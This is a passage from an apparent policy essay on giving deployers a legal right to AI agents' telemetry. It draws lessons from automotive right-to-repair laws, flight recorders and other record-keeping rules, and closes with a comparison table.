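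The judges suggested mediation, but the attorney general declined, pointing out that the office could not rewrite the statute. The court had still not ruled by 24 August, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026). That was more than five and a half years after the November 2020 vote, and an AI agent on the market at the time of the vote would have been obsolete long before then.

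The law firm Seyfarth reports that the carmakers' trade group acknowledged that Subaru and Kia had disabled telematics in 2022 models sold to Massachusetts residents. Subaru of America's *STARLINK Telematics Service Availability in Massachusetts* (2021), a notice to dealers that the company was still updating in October 2024, attributed the decision directly to the law. Those customers lost Subaru's safety and security service, although buyers in other states could still subscribe. NHTSA warned that disabling telematics could harm safety, since some systems give emergency services a car's location after a crash.

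The duty to share applied only to cars that used telematics, so a carmaker could escape it by removing the telematics. This is probably the most useful warning for people drafting a telemetry law. If the law applied only to what a vendor chose to record, the vendor could escape it by recording less. Agent vendors need traces to debug their products, so few would switch them off completely, but they could easily stop storing the version of each retrieved document. The law would have to require vendors to keep certain records as well as give access to them.

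Maine's voters approved a similar law in 2023, and it had similar problems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued, saying that the independent body meant to run the platform did not exist. In April 2026, Maine amended the law to set up a commission to oversee compliance and to move the platform's deadline to 1 September 2027. Bigelow and Wilson also report that a U.S. House committee advanced a national repair bill in May but removed its provisions on telematics.

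A telemetry law would start from a better position, because OpenTelemetry exists and several vendors already export data in its format. But if legislators required a common vocabulary before one was ready, vendors could argue, as the carmakers did, that compliance was impossible. This is another reason for the law to accept any documented format.

### What access did for repair shops and drivers

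The best measurement of the effects of any of these rights is in *The impact of the Massachusetts 2012 right to repair law* (Kahane, 2022), which found that the law increased the number and market share of small repair shops. Kahane estimated in two ways what would have happened without the law. One combined other states into an artificial Massachusetts that matched the real state's trend before the law, and the other compared the change in Massachusetts with changes elsewhere. A further check used machinery repair, which the law did not cover, as a comparison. It found an effect in the same direction, but the effect was not statistically significant.

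If something similar happened with agents, a right to telemetry might help independent monitoring firms start up and compete. But Kahane did not measure prices or the quality of repairs, so we can't tell from the study whether drivers were better off. GAO found that, nationally, independent shops' revenues grew by about 43% from 2014 to 2022, while dealerships' revenues from repairs and parts grew by 45%, but those figures include general market growth and don't isolate the effect of access to data.

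No measurement of the 2020 law's effect on repair costs is available, and the effect may have been small. Eleven of the 14 independent repair businesses and associations that GAO interviewed said shops did not yet need telematics data for repairs, because they could still get everything they needed through the socket. They were mainly concerned that carmakers might later stop using the socket, or use remote warnings to send drivers to dealerships before an independent shop knew that anything was wrong.

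Price has been a continuing problem. The national agreement promised access on "fair and reasonable terms", which left carmakers free to charge. Wiens and colleagues surveyed independent mechanics and found that 88% had turned away a repair in the previous year because they lacked the software. About one repair in five needed a carmaker's software, and for each of those, mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting. These estimates may be high, because the survey was run by campaigners for repair rights, one of whom works for iFixit, which sells repair tools and parts. In GAO's more neutral interviews, nine of the 14 independent businesses and associations described some limit on access to particular data.

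Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to make basic diagnostic software free and to cap the price of the rest. A telemetry law would probably need a price rule too. US officials have already objected to Microsoft charging extra for cloud logs.

Enforcement has also been thin. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports that eight states have right-to-repair laws of various kinds and that none had been enforced before Colorado's case. Some companies may have complied without being sued, but it seems unlikely that all did. A small retailer would have even less reason than a state to sue, so a right to telemetry would need a regulator willing to act.

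### Flight recorders

Aviation has much more experience learning from records. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as altitude and the position of the controls, and another for cockpit sounds. The airline pays for both. After a serious accident in the US, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the recorders and reads them. The aircraft's manufacturer sends engineers to help, but the board controls the investigation. This arrangement uses the manufacturer's expertise without letting the manufacturer decide what the public learns. It would be a good way to involve a vendor in investigating its own agent.

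Confidentiality rules protect flight crews. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't publish cockpit audio, although it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. Airlines also study data from ordinary flights to spot problems early. The US regulator, the FAA, has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts. A telemetry law could offer deployers similar protection when they report a fault, which would make them less likely to switch off their logs or leave faults unreported.

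However, the system is designed to prevent accidents, not to settle who pays. US law bars people suing for damages from using the board's report on the cause as evidence. If the same rule applied to agents, an investigator could find the outdated returns policy, but the retailer couldn't use the report to recover the £13,500 it might have lost. Such a board would also have time to investigate only serious failures, not wrong refunds.

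Two accidents show why it matters what a flight recorder measures. In 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its recorder stored only five kinds of flight data, and investigators could not find the cause. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Neither plane's recorder had stored the position of the rudder.

The board took more than four years to conclude that a jammed valve had probably moved the USAir plane's rudder the wrong way, and then revised its finding on the earlier crash. Meanwhile, the FAA had ordered airlines to record many more measurements. The missing rudder position is much like the missing policy version in a refund trace, since both recorders worked but left out the fact that would explain the failure.

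How long a recorder keeps its data also matters. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody stopped it in time after landing, so it recorded over the sounds of the accident. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour recorders. A customer's recorder also can't replace the manufacturer's own records, and Boeing could not find any paperwork for the factory work in which its staff had removed the panel.

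Flying has become far safer since the 1960s, but engines, radar, training and aircraft design all improved over the same period. Nearly every airliner has recorders, so we can't compare them with a group that doesn't. The case for recorders therefore rests on investigations that used their data to find a fault, which engineers then fixed. These investigations are good evidence, but they don't provide a percentage improvement in safety that could be applied to agents.

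### Records on the vendor's servers, and software that keeps changing

Unlike a car's or an airliner's, a hosted agent's full record starts out on the vendor's servers, so the deployer can't just connect a tool or recover a box. Legal ownership alone would achieve little, because a retailer that owned its agent's traces would still have to get them from the vendor. The SEC's definition of independent access and the PCI DSS rule for shared hosts both address this problem directly. A telemetry law would do better to copy those than the Driver Privacy Act, perhaps adding the wider inspection rights that EU banks have over their suppliers.

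The vendor can also change the agent at any time. After a plane crash, investigators can often test the failed part and can usually examine another aircraft of the same model. By the time the retailer investigates a refund from March, the vendor may have replaced the model and rewritten the instructions several times. The trace therefore has to identify which versions of the model and instructions were running, a detail that matters less for a crash recorder.

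Because agents change often, a fixed list of fields is also risky. A list works well for crash recorders because speed and braking mean the same thing in every car, and regulators can take years to update it. In December 2024, for example, NHTSA issued a rule to lengthen the recording before a crash from five seconds to 20. Agents might work quite differently by the time regulators updated a list for them. Legislators could instead require the vendor to record whatever the agent read, what it asked each tool to do and what each tool returned, and let a standards body define the fields.

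Telemetry is easier to improve than these older records because vendors can change software for all their customers at once, whereas airlines have to refit aircraft one by one and old cars stay on the road for decades. If investigators found that traces didn't record which version of each document an agent retrieved, a vendor could add that within weeks.

| Rule | Who makes the record | Who may read it | Who pays | What is exempt | What followed |
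|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | The broker | The broker and regulators | The broker | Records outside the SEC's list | Around $2 billion in fines over missing messages; no study of its effect on fraud |
| PCI DSS Requirement 10 | Each company that handles card data | The company and its assessors; customers of shared hosts see their own logs | The company | Systems with no bearing on card data | No study that isolates the effect of logging |
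| HIPAA audit controls | Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | The organisation and regulators; patients can't see the log | The organisation | Systems without electronic patient data | Far fewer repeat offences in one trial of warnings based on logs |
| Event data recorders and the 2015 Act | The carmaker's recorder | The owner or lessee; others with consent or under an exception | The carmaker for the recorder; the reader for the retrieval tool | Cars without a recorder | Most cars have recorders; no good estimate of the Act's effect on safety |
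| Massachusetts law of 2020 | The carmaker's telematics system | The owner, and repair shops the owner authorises | Not specified | Cars without telematics, and data unrelated to repair | Two carmakers switched off telematics; appeal undecided in August 2026; no measured effect on repair costs |
| Flight recorders | Recorders on the airline's aircraft | Accident investigators; airlines for routine flight data | The airline | Most small private aircraft | Investigators found faults that engineers fixed; no controlled study |
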